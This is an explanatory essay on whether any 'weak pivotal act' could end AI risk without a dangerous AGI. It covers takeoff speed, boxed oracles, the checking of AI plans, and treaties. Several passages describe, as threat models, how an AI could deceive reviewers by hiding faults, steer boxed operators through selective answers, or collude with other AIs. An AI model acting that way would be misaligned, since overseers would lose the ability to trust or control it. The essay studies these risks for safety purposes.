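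The critic answered that the sentence about a smooth process can mean two things. One is that no smooth path to safety exists, which the critic found highly implausible. The other is that such paths exist but the world will not follow one without deliberate effort, which is plausible but does not imply a single major event. The critic preferred to look for "steering forces", such as profit or professional culture, that could pull developers in a good direction. For example, developers might want alignment tools because such tools help make their products more competitive.

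The critic compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence so that one failure does not lead to the next. A special police team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster with a heroic act, by storming the control room and stopping the reactor safely. But most of the safety of nuclear plants comes from other kinds of intervention, and the critic expected the same of AI.

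The comparison supports the claim that layers work, but only where somebody has authority over the whole plant. No one has that authority over the world's AI developers, and a developer who skips the layers endangers everybody. A commenter on Christiano's post shared the critic's hope about the steering forces, saying that nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. But Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. The critic did not claim that the steering forces would be enough by themselves.

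Raemon defended part of the idea, writing that many vague plans sound helpful but would not end the acute risk period even if people carried out all of them together. The critic agreed that it is worth asking what safe end a plan implies, but mainly disputed the assumption that small changes generally do not add up. In the falling-hazard model, small changes add up if they keep the sum of the hazards finite. This is possible, as the critic held, but Raemon is right that a list of helpful measures doesn't show that they would do so.

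### How much time gradual measures get

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition. Kosoy traces several disagreements between Christiano and Yudkowsky to their views on its speed. As she describes their views, Christiano expects fairly smooth progress, with several developers adopting each advance and the economy using it widely before the next one builds on it. Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps, important advances that have little economic effect beforehand, and a winner who takes everything.

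All of Christiano's ways of reducing the risk need time between AI that is useful and AI that can kill everyone. Researchers need that time to get help with alignment, officials to watch a demonstration and pass a law, and owners of aligned AIs to secure computers before an attacker reaches them. They can start before the acute risk period begins if takeoff is slow, but not if it is fast.

The next table uses the six developers again to show how much this matters. In each row the hazard eventually halves every year, and the rows differ only in when the halving starts.

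| When the halving starts | Hazard per developer in the first dangerous year | Long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| Two years before the danger | 1.25% | 86% |
| When the danger begins | 5% | 54% |
| Two years later | 5% | 29% |
| Five years later | 5% | 12% |

Although Christiano's forecast is called a "slow takeoff", he expects the transformation to take years rather than decades and sees a real chance that it will take only months. But in 2022 he thought its start was probably some way off, and he gave roughly a 15 percent chance of a singularity, or runaway technological change, by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040.

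One commenter argued that if Christiano raised the first figure to 50 percent, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments, less progress in alignment and fewer useful warnings. The commenter also described a slower future in which people are still in control in 2035, have lived through minor AI disasters, have probably signed treaties and have ten times as many outstanding alignment researchers. The commenter thought that future had a better than even chance of turning out well, but did not expect it to happen.

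Kosoy argues that smooth progress so far would not guarantee a slow takeoff, using a modified version of a growth model that Christiano had used. In the original model, capability *x* grows at a rate of *x*², so it follows a hyperbola, rising smoothly but reaching infinity at a definite date. Christiano also assumed that a new technology starts out worse than the old one, so the best available capability does not jump when the new technology overtakes the old. Kosoy suggests that AI designed specifically to improve itself could follow a second, steeper hyperbola.

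As a made-up example, suppose the old curve is heading for infinity in year 20, and the new one, growing ten times as fast at any given level, overtakes it in year 10. Capability does not jump in year 10, but anyone who had extrapolated the old curve would have expected ten more years, and now only one remains. No real technology reaches infinity, but a government that had planned its laws around the old curve would be nine years late. Christiano thinks such a switch is unlikely because he expects AI to get gradually better at improving itself, by doing the same kind of research that people do. Kosoy offers theoretical models to support her view, and in 2022 neither side had measurements of AI systems doing their own research.

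Although Kosoy finds a fairly fast takeoff plausible, she shares some of Christiano's dislike of the term "pivotal act", which she says carries too many assumptions and tends to derail discussion into unproductive political arguments. She prefers to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. One or many developers might build it, and they might switch it on in a day or assemble it over years. She still holds that somebody must design an aligned AI capable enough to be part of that defence. Her version of the requirement therefore doesn't call for a single act or a single developer, but it still excludes the possibility of protecting the world by preventing anyone from getting the necessary chips.

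## Whether a weak and safe system could do it

Kosoy's defence system and Yudkowsky's pivotal act both require an AI capable enough to be dangerous if its builders fail to align it. If an AI too weak to be dangerous could do the same job, people could protect the world before anyone solved alignment. The no-weak-act claim is that no such AI could do it, and the claim is easiest to examine by comparing three levels of capability.

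Suppose for now that a single number measures capability. Let *U* be the most that people can do unaided, *R* the capability that some act requires, and *S* the highest capability at which an AI is passively safe. An act that would stop the other developers is a weak pivotal act if

*U* < *R* < *S*

If *R* is below *U*, people can perform the act today. If *R* is above *S*, only a dangerous AI can perform it. Yudkowsky claims that no sufficient act has an *R* between *U* and *S*.

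He could be right in two ways. There may be no gap between *U* and *S*, because any AI that can do what people can't is already a threat to them. Or there may be a gap, but every act big enough to stop the other developers requires more capability than that range allows.

Yudkowsky has argued for both. In item 10 of the list, he says that anything substantially smarter than its operators poses a threat at any realistic level of capability. He was a little more optimistic in his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, where they discussed how capable an AI trained only to answer questions could become before it tried to take over the world. Yudkowsky thought people could probably get some useful output from an AGI at the level of a "village idiot" if it had trained only on fields like mathematics, but he was more worried about one at the level of Einstein. That puts *S* somewhere near the human range.

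The second argument depends on a search for acts, which Yudkowsky says failed "not for want of people looking". Little of that search happened in public. LessWrong's index of posts on pivotal acts includes several proposals from 2024 and 2025, but none of its posts from those years drew more than nine comments. One commentator on the list pointed out that anybody with a workable idea would probably keep it quiet because it would be too shocking to publish. Public silence is therefore weak evidence that no such act exists, and outsiders can't judge how thorough the private search was.

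### Capability as a profile

Capability is a profile of separate skills, and a system can be superhuman in one and helpless in the rest. A chess program plays better than any person and is safe, but that doesn't show that an AI far above people in general can be safe. A weak pivotal act needs a system that has the skills the act requires but is weak in those that would make it dangerous.

Whether an AI can be both capable enough and safe depends on how closely its skills are linked, as a made-up example shows. Suppose people score 10 in both mathematics and manipulation, some act requires a score of 30 in mathematics and no skill at manipulation, and an AI is passively safe as long as it scores below 8 in manipulation. An AI that scored 30 in mathematics and 2 in manipulation could perform the act safely. But suppose training in mathematics also improves manipulation, so that an AI's manipulation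 score is always at least some fraction *λ* of its mathematics score. An AI that can perform the act then scores at least 30*λ* in manipulation, so it can be passively safe only if *λ* is below 8/30, or about 0.27.

Yudkowsky thinks the real *λ* is high. He gives the example of an AI that drives red cars, which could drive blue ones with hardly any change because both tasks use the same ability. He told Ngo that people who don't know what proving theorems has in common with manipulating humans will systematically overestimate how easily an AI could have one ability without the other. Ngo answered that people who don't know how abilities work also have the opposite bias and tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would assume that any mind able to see could also hear.

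Ngo suggested ways to keep an AI's skills apart. For example, developers could train it on experiments that last a few hours or days, so that it reasons well in the short run but forgets what it is doing over a month. Yudkowsky already included this kind of limit among the tactics he would use, though he didn't think all of them together would make the AI safe. He mentioned that TransformerXL, a language model trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), could then handle about 4,000, so the length of its training passages had not limited what it could do.

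Yudkowsky also relies on differences between skills when he chooses his own pivotal act. He would rather run a superintelligence that engineers nanosystems than one that solves alignment, because solving alignment requires writing AI code and understanding human psychology in detail. He and Ngo therefore agree that a system's mix of skills matters for safety, but disagree about how much safety developers can gain by shaping it.

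AI systems have turned out to be quite uneven in their skills. In Epoch AI's interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes mathematical research as a "high-dimensional skill" that differs from solving contest problems. He questions whether a tool speeds up research if it helps a mathematician find a lemma in a paper but not have a good idea. This supports Ngo's view that a system can be strong in one skill and weak in another. However, the weaker skill may be the one that the pivotal act needs.

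### How the requirement depends on governments

The other problem with a single scale is that *R* doesn't depend on the act alone. Yudkowsky says that people can't solve the problem now because their opponents are "on roughly the same level" as they are. That is true of one AI company facing another, but not of a government facing a company on its own territory. The government could close the company with a court order and a few police officers. Stopping every developer is hard mainly because governments have not decided to do it, or would have to overcome other governments.

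In the next table, people have a capability of 10, and an AI is passively safe up to 12. The figures for *R* are invented to show the pattern.

| Attitude of the main governments | Capability required | Who could end the danger |
|---|---|---|
| They oppose any limit on AI | 40 | Only a dangerous AI |
| They want a limit but can't agree on or check one | 11 | People with a weak AI |
| They are ready to enforce a ban | 6 | People by themselves |

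A weak AI changes the outcome only in the middle row. If *S* is close to *U*, that row covers a narrow range of political conditions, and the world could pass through them quickly. This may be one reason weak pivotal acts are hard to think of, because people who assume hostile governments find every weak act insufficient, and those who assume willing governments see no need for the AI.

### How a pivotal system would run and how it would learn

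Items 9, 11 and 30 give further reasons for the no-weak-act claim. In item 9 Yudkowsky says the builders would have to operate the system in conditions where it could kill everybody, and rely on its design to keep it from doing so. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that prevent this.

The comparison shows what he means by passive safety, but it assumes that a pivotal system must be powerful. It also leaves out containment, which is a different kind of safety from weakness or alignment. Some proposed weak acts use an AI that would be dangerous if released but is kept in a "box", which restricts how it can affect the outside world. Yudkowsky objects in item 36 that boxes work only on relatively weak AIs, because the human operators are not secure systems.

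In item 11, Yudkowsky considers how the AI would learn. Developers train an AI by letting it attempt a task many times and adjusting it after each attempt. They could not afford a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology, and they would not get a thousand tries at burning all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI must therefore learn on cheap, safe tasks and then apply its skill to an expensive and dangerous one. He says there is no known case where developers could train a safe level of ability in a safe setting and then use it to save the world.

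Christiano rejects this in disagreement 15 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects early powerful AIs to train on smaller tasks with quick feedback, and to combine those skills in large projects that involve many humans at first. Human engineers already work this way. The members of the team that first landed people on the moon had already designed valves and calculated orbits many times.

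One commenter on Christiano's post thought Christiano had misread item 11. The commenter, who was unsure of this reading, took Yudkowsky to be saying that training on small tasks either leaves the AI too weak to build nanotechnology or teaches it the general core of intelligence, in which case it kills people once they give it the real job. Christiano's answer deals with the cost of practice, but it deals with this dilemma only if small tasks can teach useful skills without the dangerous general one, which is again the question about *λ*.

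A project made of many limited AIs could build nanotechnology, so the project as a whole isn't weak, even if no single AI in it could do much harm. The AIs would endanger their owners only if enough of them worked together. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. Christiano thinks the early ones will be too messy for that and will have to judge one another by their behaviour, as people do. If he is right, dividing up the work gives some protection during the period when people most need it.

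### Whether people could check the plan

In item 30, Yudkowsky argues that people couldn't make a powerful AI safe by checking its plan before they carried it out. If they can't already perform the act, the plan must rely on something the AI knows and they don't, even if only that these steps lead to that result. They therefore can't work out everything the steps will do. An AI whose plans they could fully understand would, he says, be much weaker than they are in that field. In his view, a plan that people could check and that could save the world is another kind of weak pivotal act that doesn't exist.

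Yet people can often check answers they couldn't have found, such as the combination of a safe. In disagreement 19, Christiano says Yudkowsky's claim fits badly with experience in research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and a customer can tell whether a program is useful without being able to write it.

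Christiano's examples mostly involve people who are trying to do good work. Finding their mistakes is different from finding faults that a designer has hidden on purpose. Suppose a design has 1,000 parts, and the reviewers would find any fault in 990 of them but none in the other 10, which they understand too poorly. If an honest mistake is equally likely to be in any part, they catch it 99 percent of the time, but they never catch a hostile designer who puts the fault in one of the 10. Their success with honest designers would be almost no evidence that they could catch a hostile one.

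In an extreme example from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Supporters of checking reply that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. If the AI submits something that the reviewers can't follow, they can ask for a clearer version. They can also have a second AI look for faults, since confirming a fault is usually easier than finding one. For example, the second AI can prove that a program has a security hole by breaking in. Christiano similarly proposes selecting AIs for raising compelling objections to each other's plans.

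This answer is good where a test can settle the argument, as with software, but weaker where no one can run a test, as with the claim that some method will keep a future superintelligence loyal. Jurors sometimes reach the wrong verdict even after hearing a lawyer attack the other side's case. People also can't use the number of deceptive designs they have caught to estimate how many would get past them.

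Checking may also become harder even without deception. *The Verification Horizon*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that write software, reports that complex solutions are now easy to produce and that checking them reliably is the harder problem, because every test only approximates what the user wants. This counts against Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing in "virtually every domain", although the paper concerns ordinary software, not plans to save the world.

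Some researchers want to replace human judgment with mathematical proof. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that people demand a safety proof for each action an AI recommends. A small, reliable program can check such a proof whatever the aims of the AI that wrote it, even if the proof is far too long for a person to read. The formal version of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, fills roughly half a million lines of code and expands to hundreds of millions of elementary steps. A computer has checked them all.

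Such a proof would satisfy the spirit of item 30's test, since people would know that a plan was safe without following every step. But it would show only that the plan is safe in a mathematical model of the world. If the model left out how people's lungs react to some new particle, a plan with a valid proof could still be fatal. For this reason, Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI*, which sets out a research area for the British funding agency ARIA, proposes combining proofs with scientific models of the world and says that researchers should start developing such models now. So item 30 is too strong as a general statement about what people can check, though it is much more convincing about plans that involve the open world and come from an AI with reasons to lie.

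### Three questions for each proposal

Item 7's three conditions serve as tests for any proposed weak act. The table applies them to the six best-known kinds of proposal.

| Proposal | Would it stop other developers? | Is the AI passively safe? | Can people do it already? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oracle that only proves theorems | Nobody has shown how | Perhaps, with a narrow enough prover or a secure box | No |
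| A boxed AI that writes an alignment textbook | Indirectly, if the book is right and the right people use it | Doubtful | No |
| Fifty uploaded researchers at 10,000 times speed | Not by itself | No | No |
| AI-assisted enhancement of human intelligence | Not in time, unless development halts first | Possibly | Not to the degree required |
| Automated alignment research | Not by itself, but it could lower every developer's hazard | At first, and then less and less | In part, but slowly |
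| AI that helps people agree and verify | Only if governments are willing | Yes, for most uses | Largely |

### The theorem prover

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and the most restricted kind only proves theorems. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if such an AI could perform a pivotal act without having to explain its theorems to humans, that line of research would "immediately trump everything else". He imagined a world where aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He said people in that world might save themselves with a shallow mind that had memorized a huge number of patterns in proofs. He thought it plausible that a superhuman prover without goals in the wider world would be much easier to build than other powerful AIs.

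Yudkowsky therefore accepts that *S* may be well above *U* in mathematics, but he denies that theorems are enough. In a later exchange with Ngo, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he said he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends, but less so with one designing nanomachinery. He called these different orders of problem and said it was no coincidence that only the second offers a path to pivotal impact.

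In the strictest design, the AI hands its proof to a checking program that reports a single bit, 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, and the operators then destroy the proof. This leaves the AI almost no way to influence anybody, but it also gives people very little they can use. MIRI's side of the debate has estimated that if its researchers had always had such a machine, some branches of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own field would have gained perhaps a week or a month, because they spent most of their time thinking up theorems and rarely knew exactly which one they wanted to prove.

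*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* contains the best defence of the idea, because it describes a way to get whole designs out of a boxed AI safely. Suppose people can state mathematically what a design must do, and a program can quickly check whether a given design does it. They first ask yes-or-no questions to find the length of the shortest valid design. Then they ask whether any valid design of that length begins with a 0, and continue bit by bit until they have the whole design. A design of about a million bits takes about a million questions, plus some twenty to find the length. If several valid designs tie for shortest, the procedure picks the one that comes first in alphabetical order, so the AI cannot influence which design people get.

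The AI has to prove every answer, and it is hard to prove that *no* design begins in a certain way. The author therefore uses interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover and keeps its own random choices secret. A theorem shows that interactive proofs can settle any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation would take.

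The oracle could clearly prove theorems and design software, but the author concedes that those uses are probably not pivotal. A design for nanotechnology would be pivotal, but nobody knows whether people could write the mathematical specification. The AI can also choose not to answer, so it could steer people towards its own plan by answering some questions and not others. With just 20 questions, it has over a million ways of choosing which to answer. The author calls this a "potentially fatal obstacle", and notes that people could settle on their questions in advance only if they already had a strategy.

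So the oracle may be safe, but it isn't sufficient for a pivotal act unless somebody finds the right theorem or writes the right specification. An oracle that could design nanotechnology also wouldn't be weak. Its safety would depend on its box, and anyone who removed the box would have a dangerous AI.

### The boxed textbook

In the discussion that followed the list, one reader proposed asking a future language model to write a textbook on alignment. The model would be about as capable as ten copies of the mathematician Terence Tao working for twenty years, and human experts would check the book. The reader thought that ten Taos could probably solve alignment, but would find it much harder to slip a malicious error past the experts. Humans evolved to resist manipulation but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything should overtake them in mathematics first. The operators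 could also have the AI write several books, resetting it each time so that it didn't know about the others, and compare the results.

Christiano's disagreement 25 strengthens this defence. He thinks that a mind with a human profile of abilities would become superhuman at research and at persuasion around the same time, but that developers can favour research by training the AI mainly on it, providing tools designed for it, and having many AIs work on it together, whereas an AI trying to win an argument has to manipulate people alone.

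Yudkowsky wrote in the preamble to the list that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But he would dispute that an AI able to write such a textbook is weak. Other readers raised the same objection. They said that most of the work in alignment is understanding agents that build other agents, which involves understanding deception, rather than proving difficult theorems. The design also has to withstand attack, so its author has to think like an attacker. The first reader replied that being good at computer security doesn't make a person good at deceiving people, and that it is very hard to deceive someone who can rerun your mind at will.

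That reply makes the box more credible, but accepting a textbook from a possible deceiver is still risky. The book is long, experts would have to rely on parts they couldn't have worked out themselves, and the first full test of its method would be the first critical try. Comparing several books can catch errors that differ between them but not an error they all share, which is likely if the same model wrote them all. The proposal would be a weak pivotal act if *λ* were low enough, but its supporters cannot measure *λ* before they have to trust the book.

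### Faster and better human minds

Uploading the fifty researchers in Arbital's example is attractive because the minds doing the research would be human, so nobody would have to give them human values.

Uploading the fifty people is a good example of a pivotal act in Arbital's wide sense but a poor example of a weak one, because the AI that uploads them fails the safety test. Arbital's version of this AI cannot model human minds in detail, but it can design and deploy molecular nanotechnology, which it uses to build the brain scanner. Such an AI is narrow but not weak, and its makers would have to align it. The uploads would also be powerful enough to take over the world if they wanted to, so people would be relying on the character of fifty individuals. Ordinary neuroscience might produce uploads one day without the AI, but not within the year or so that item 7 allows.

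Enhancing human intelligence might require a less dangerous AI. A system that predicts how genes affect the brain would not obviously need to understand politics or write code. Since 2023, Yudkowsky has spoken of enhancement as one of the few hopeful routes. In a March 2023 essay for *Time*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, but said he might make one exception, for AIs trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology and not on text from the internet. He would drop the exception at once if it complicated the ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, again suggested making people smarter as a way forward once AI development has stopped.

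The exception suggests that Yudkowsky thinks a narrow AI could be useful in biology without being an unacceptable danger. It doesn't contradict item 7, since in his plan governments first stop the other developers, and the enhanced people then use the time to solve alignment. Enhancement could matter a great deal after a successful halt, but without one it is too slow to be a weak pivotal act. A method that works only on embryos would take about two decades to produce an adult researcher, and a method for adults would still need trials.

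### Automated alignment research

Ngo first suggested in the dialogue that AIs could "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky answered that anyone who could safely do that should do some other pivotal act first, because that act would need less alignment. He said science is more dangerous to automate than theorem proving because humans have to understand and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it usually has to plan experiments, which means looking for actions that have particular effects. He agreed that an AI which only studied data from other people's experiments would be less dangerous, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only that.

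Christiano makes the strongest case in this group, and it doesn't require the AI to have insights beyond human reach. In disagreement 7 he expects AIs to help meaningfully with alignment research well before they are catastrophically dangerous. In disagreement 22 he adds that their large advantages in speed and cost may let them transform the world while they still understand much of it no better than people do. A thousand cheap, tireless assistants could run experiments that a small human team would never get to, and none of them would have to be smarter than its supervisors. Items 10 and 30, by contrast, both concern an AI that knows or understands more than the people using it.

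Christiano concedes that AI help doesn't make the problem go away, since it is unclear why AIs would solve alignment if humans don't. The supervisors also have to recognize good work, and progress is harder to score in alignment than in software. As the assistants improve, they become more useful, but at some point nobody can call them passively safe anymore. Nobody knows whether the decisive results come before or after that point, although by 2026 experiments with language models had begun to provide evidence.

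Automated alignment research fails item 7's first test if the test requires one act to prevent every other AGI, since even a complete solution would not stop a developer who ignored it. That is a narrow reason to dismiss the proposal. If the solution were cheap and most developers used it, each of them would pose less danger, and the leading developer could use it to align a more powerful system for whatever remained to be done. Of all the proposals, this one has the best chance of making a weak AI matter, though it would reach safety in several steps.

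### Help with agreements

Narrow AI could help people reach and enforce an agreement to stop. It could translate and compare draft treaties, search satellite images for undeclared data centres, or flag suspicious purchases of chips. These systems don't need to plan or to understand their operators, and they are the clearest examples of passively safe AI among the proposals. Yudkowsky mainly objects that they are insufficient. In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he asked about countries that refuse to submit, and that question applies here too.

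*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, posted under the name azsantosk in April 2022, proposes a more specific plan, in which people use a theorem-proving AI to earn 100 billion dollars or more by solving formally defined problems in fields such as finance and materials science. The money would fund an international organization that watches for dangerous AGI research, persuades those doing it to stop, and builds support for a ban enforced by states. For comparison, the author puts the yearly budget of the National Security Agency at 10 billion dollars and that of the Central Intelligence Agency at 15 billion. At those rates, 100 billion dollars would fund an organization the size of the first for ten years, or the second for nearly seven.

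A commenter pointed out that this is two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The commenter would be surprised if the money came from the AI rather than from a rich donor or a government. The author agreed that a donor was perhaps more likely, and added that people could then start right away without waiting for the AI. The author also admitted having thought much less about how the organization would stop dangerous research. The AI would therefore help mainly with raising money, which is the easier part of the plan.

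Its strongest defence is that whether people can already do something is sometimes a matter of degree. Inspectors could in principle examine every satellite photograph by hand, but this might cost so much that no government would agree to it. If AI cut the cost by 99 percent, states could become willing to sign an agreement that had been possible only in theory. This corresponds to the middle row of the table of government attitudes. It would be a real weak pivotal act if doubts about verification were the last thing preventing an agreement, but cheaper inspection won't stop anyone if governments don't want an agreement at all.

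An act that fails the third test, unlike one that fails either of the other two, can still disprove the requirement claim. If people could stop every developer without AI, nobody would need a powerful AGI to do it, so the requirement claim would be false. Item 7 would still be true, because the act would not count as a weak pivotal act.

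## Prediction, judgment or definition

If a treaty stopped every AI developer, item 7 would still be true, but only because of how Yudkowsky worded it. Item 4 is a prediction, and would be wrong if rivals turned out to need ten years to catch up with the leader. Item 6 is a judgment about what to do, and could be bad advice even if every fact behind it were correct, since someone might find a plan with better odds. Yudkowsky mixes definitions, predictions and judgments, often within one sentence, so two people who argue about pivotal acts may be arguing about different things.

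One way to separate the statements is to ask what would make a well-informed supporter abandon each one. An observation can lead them to abandon an empirical claim, and a better plan a strategic judgment. Neither can refute a definition, although people may decide that it groups the wrong things together.

### Items 4 to 7, sentence by sentence

Most of item 4 is prediction. Its most exact prediction is that five more actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the first. Nobody can check this directly before someone has that capability, but people can measure how long rivals take to match a leader at less dangerous tasks. Yudkowsky's remark that joint restraint only delays the time limit follows from the trend towards ever weaker actors gaining the capability, so it isn't a separate prediction. The inference fails if the restraint reaches all of those actors or if researchers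 use the delay to solve alignment.

The item's opening words, that people can't just "decide not to build AGI", are harder to classify. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong writer lc calls the item "probably wrong" and argues that existing governments could prevent the development of AI for more than two years if they were serious about it, even if algorithms kept improving. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky meant a very long period, and that somebody in a small country with GPUs would eventually build AGI. Both may be right, because lc is describing what states could do for a few years, while the commenter doubts that restraint can last.

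lc also cites Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Soares against him. The book's authors want governments to stop AI development, so Yudkowsky evidently doesn't think a halt is impossible. But a person can ask for a halt and still expect governments to refuse. In that case "can't" is a forecast about politics, and a confident one.

In item 5 Yudkowsky says that when someone suggests a safe-looking use of AI, it "almost always" turns out to be either dangerous or insufficient. That leaves room for an exception, and a single exception might be enough to save the world. In item 7 he says without qualification that there are no exceptions.

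Item 6 starts with a judgment about what "we need" to do, which depends on forecasts of how much power would be enough, how soon rivals would arrive and what governments would do in the meantime. The item also includes a forecast about public opinion, that every known pivotal act will stay outside the Overton window. Yudkowsky expects this, and he would be wrong if mainstream politicians began to propose one.

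Item 7 gives two standards of success for a pivotal act. The first is that the act must prevent any other AGI "from destroying the world a year later". The second, a few sentences later, is that it must prevent any other AGI "from coming into existence". A defence that left rival AGIs running but harmless would meet only the first standard. The second standard makes it easier to defend the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, but it also makes the claim less important, because people could survive without meeting that standard.

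Yudkowsky also moves from what people can't do to what they "could not figure out how to do", which is a different obstacle. A government may know how to inspect ten thousand buildings but not have enough inspectors. An AI that supplied the labour would make the inspection possible without knowing anything its operators don't. So his argument that the AI must surpass its operators' understanding applies only where ignorance holds them back.

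| Statement | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Five more actors can destroy the world two years after the first (item 4) | Prediction | Rivals take much longer to match the leader, or far fewer of them do |
| Ever weaker groups will be able to do it (item 4) | Prediction | The resources needed for a given capability stop falling |
| People can't just decide not to build AGI (item 4) | Forecast about politics | Governments agree on a halt and enforce it |
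| Safe uses of AI almost always fail to stop the next developer (item 5) | Generalization from past proposals | Several safe uses that would stop them |
| Someone must align an AI for one very large task (item 6) | Strategic judgment | A plan with better odds that doesn't need such an AI |
| Burning all GPUs mildly overestimates the power needed (item 6) | Empirical estimate | A sufficient act that needs far less power |
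| Known pivotal acts will stay outside the Overton window (item 6) | Prediction | Mainstream politicians openly propose one |
| An AI able to stop all the others is not passively safe (item 7) | Empirical, if the speaker defines the two properties separately | A system that could stop them but couldn't do great harm |
| The meanings of "pivotal" and "passively safe" | Definition | No fact, though the terms may mislead |
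| An act doesn't count if people can do it now without AI (item 7) | Definition | No fact, though the exclusion may hide good options |

The strategic judgment depends on more than the forecasts above and below it in the table. Suppose a researcher gives a treaty a 20 percent chance of success if she works on it, and an aligned pivotal AI a 5 percent chance if she works on that instead. She can agree with Yudkowsky that governments will probably refuse to act and still work on the treaty. If the two figures were swapped, she should plan for the AI. The argument "Governments will not act, so plan for AI to do it" is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the chance that the AI plan works, which Yudkowsky himself considers very low.

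Some critics have a more fundamental objection to the judgment. They say that stopping people from building AGI is a political problem, because it restricts their freedom, and that a pivotal act is an attempt to solve it with a weapon. Supporters can answer that every plan they know of has a difficult step, including the political ones, and that some of the controls needed to keep people from training AI at home would be authoritarian too. Measuring chips or algorithms would not settle this dispute, since it is partly about what people are justified in doing to each other in an emergency.

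### Whether item 7 is circular

One LessWrong reader had often seen the phrase "there are no weak pivotal acts" but couldn't find an explanation of it. In *Is this a weak pivotal act*, the reader proposed nanobots that eat "evil AGIs" and nothing else, and guessed that others might not call this weak because detecting and eating AGIs was too active or because it would be illegal. Someone replied that a weak act has to be safe because the AI is weak, which rules out any act that would end in catastrophe if the AI weren't aligned. The reader had assumed that "weak" meant something like politically inoffensive, and conceded that under the real definition such an act was very hard and "probably impossible" to find.

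Learning what a word meant was enough to make the reader agree, though the reader had learned nothing new about AI. Exchanges like this make people suspect a circular argument. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the critic of the concept described how the circularity might arise. People first divide AI systems into strong ones, which are capable of pivotal acts, and weak ones, which are not. They then apply the same division to other things, saying for example that a tool for looking inside an AI helps with weak systems but not with strong ones. The critic thought that people who continue this way end up with many labels and few quantities that vary by degree.

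If "weak" means incapable of a pivotal act, then the claim that no weak system can perform one is true by definition. It would hold even if a pocket calculator could end the acute risk period, because the calculator would then count as strong. A developer could not use the claim to determine which systems are safe to build.

Yudkowsky, however, defines the two terms independently. He calls a system passively safe when it is too weak to do great harm, and an act pivotal when it stops other developers. Drugs have a similar pair of thresholds, the smallest dose that cures and the smallest dose that does serious harm. "No harmless dose of this drug will cure you" is true of some drugs and false of others, and doctors have to find out which. If a harmless dose were defined as one too small to have any effect, the sentence would be true of every drug by definition.

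"There are no pivotal weak acts" can be read in three ways. It can be a definition, which makes it true but useless. It can be a prediction that any AI able to stop the other developers will also be able to do great harm. Or it can be advice to plan as though no weak act will be found, which may be sensible even if one exists, because nobody can carry out an act that nobody has thought of.

The predictive reading is the one that supports Yudkowsky's argument, but it requires him to be able to tell whether a system is dangerous without first asking whether it is useful. One way would be to imagine the system with the worst possible goals and the access its job requires, and ask how many people it could kill. His figure of a billion deaths, from the preamble to the list, could serve as the limit. He also has to accept that one counterexample would refute him, since he says that no weak pivotal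 act exists.

He seems to accept this. Besides what he told Ngo about theorem provers, he has said that somebody might think of a pivotal use for one tomorrow, and that MIRI would then make it a high priority. This suggests that he doesn't regard the claim that no weak pivotal act exists as true by definition.

Yudkowsky also needs a reason to expect danger and usefulness to go together in every case, and his reasons differ from one kind of act to another. The connection is plain for the GPU-burner, since machines that can hunt down chips all over the world could probably hunt people. But a program that looks for data centres in satellite photographs is harmless, so he can exclude it only by saying that it wouldn't be enough. For forceful acts, then, he relies on a claim about technology, which in the three-level model is an estimate of where passive safety ends. For gentle acts he relies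 mainly on a claim about how governments and companies would respond, which is an estimate of how much capability the act needs. Someone could accept his estimate of the danger and still think he is too pessimistic about governments.

lc complains that much of the list depends on "underspecified adjectives", such as "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence". Of item 9, in which Yudkowsky says that the builders must run their system where it could kill everybody, lc writes only that it is "kind of a truism". A commenter answered that some of the short items are there to state the basics explicitly, so that everyone has them in mind. That is a fair defence of an obvious sentence in a long list. It doesn't help when the dispute is about where the danger begins, because both sides can agree that a dangerous system is dangerous and still disagree about every actual system.

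Someone could defend item 7 as a definition and then use it as a prediction. Another commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* criticized the orthogonality thesis on similar grounds, saying that its weak form is true but irrelevant and its strong form goes further than anyone can justify. A simple precaution with item 7 is to ask the speaker to name the most capable system that would still count as weak. If the speaker names one, people can look for pivotal acts it could perform. If the speaker answers that no system able to perform a pivotal act counts as weak, they are using item 7 as a definition again.

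### What a treaty would refute

A treaty that people enforced without AI would refute the requirement claim, but it could not count against item 7, the claim that no weak pivotal act exists. If the requirement claim is true, item 7 must be true as well, because a weak act would make the powerful AGI unnecessary. But item 7 could be true and the requirement claim false, since people might be able to stop the developers themselves or reduce the hazard in many small steps.

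| What ends the danger | Requirement claim | No-weak-act claim |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on a treaty and enforce it without AI | Refuted | Not affected |
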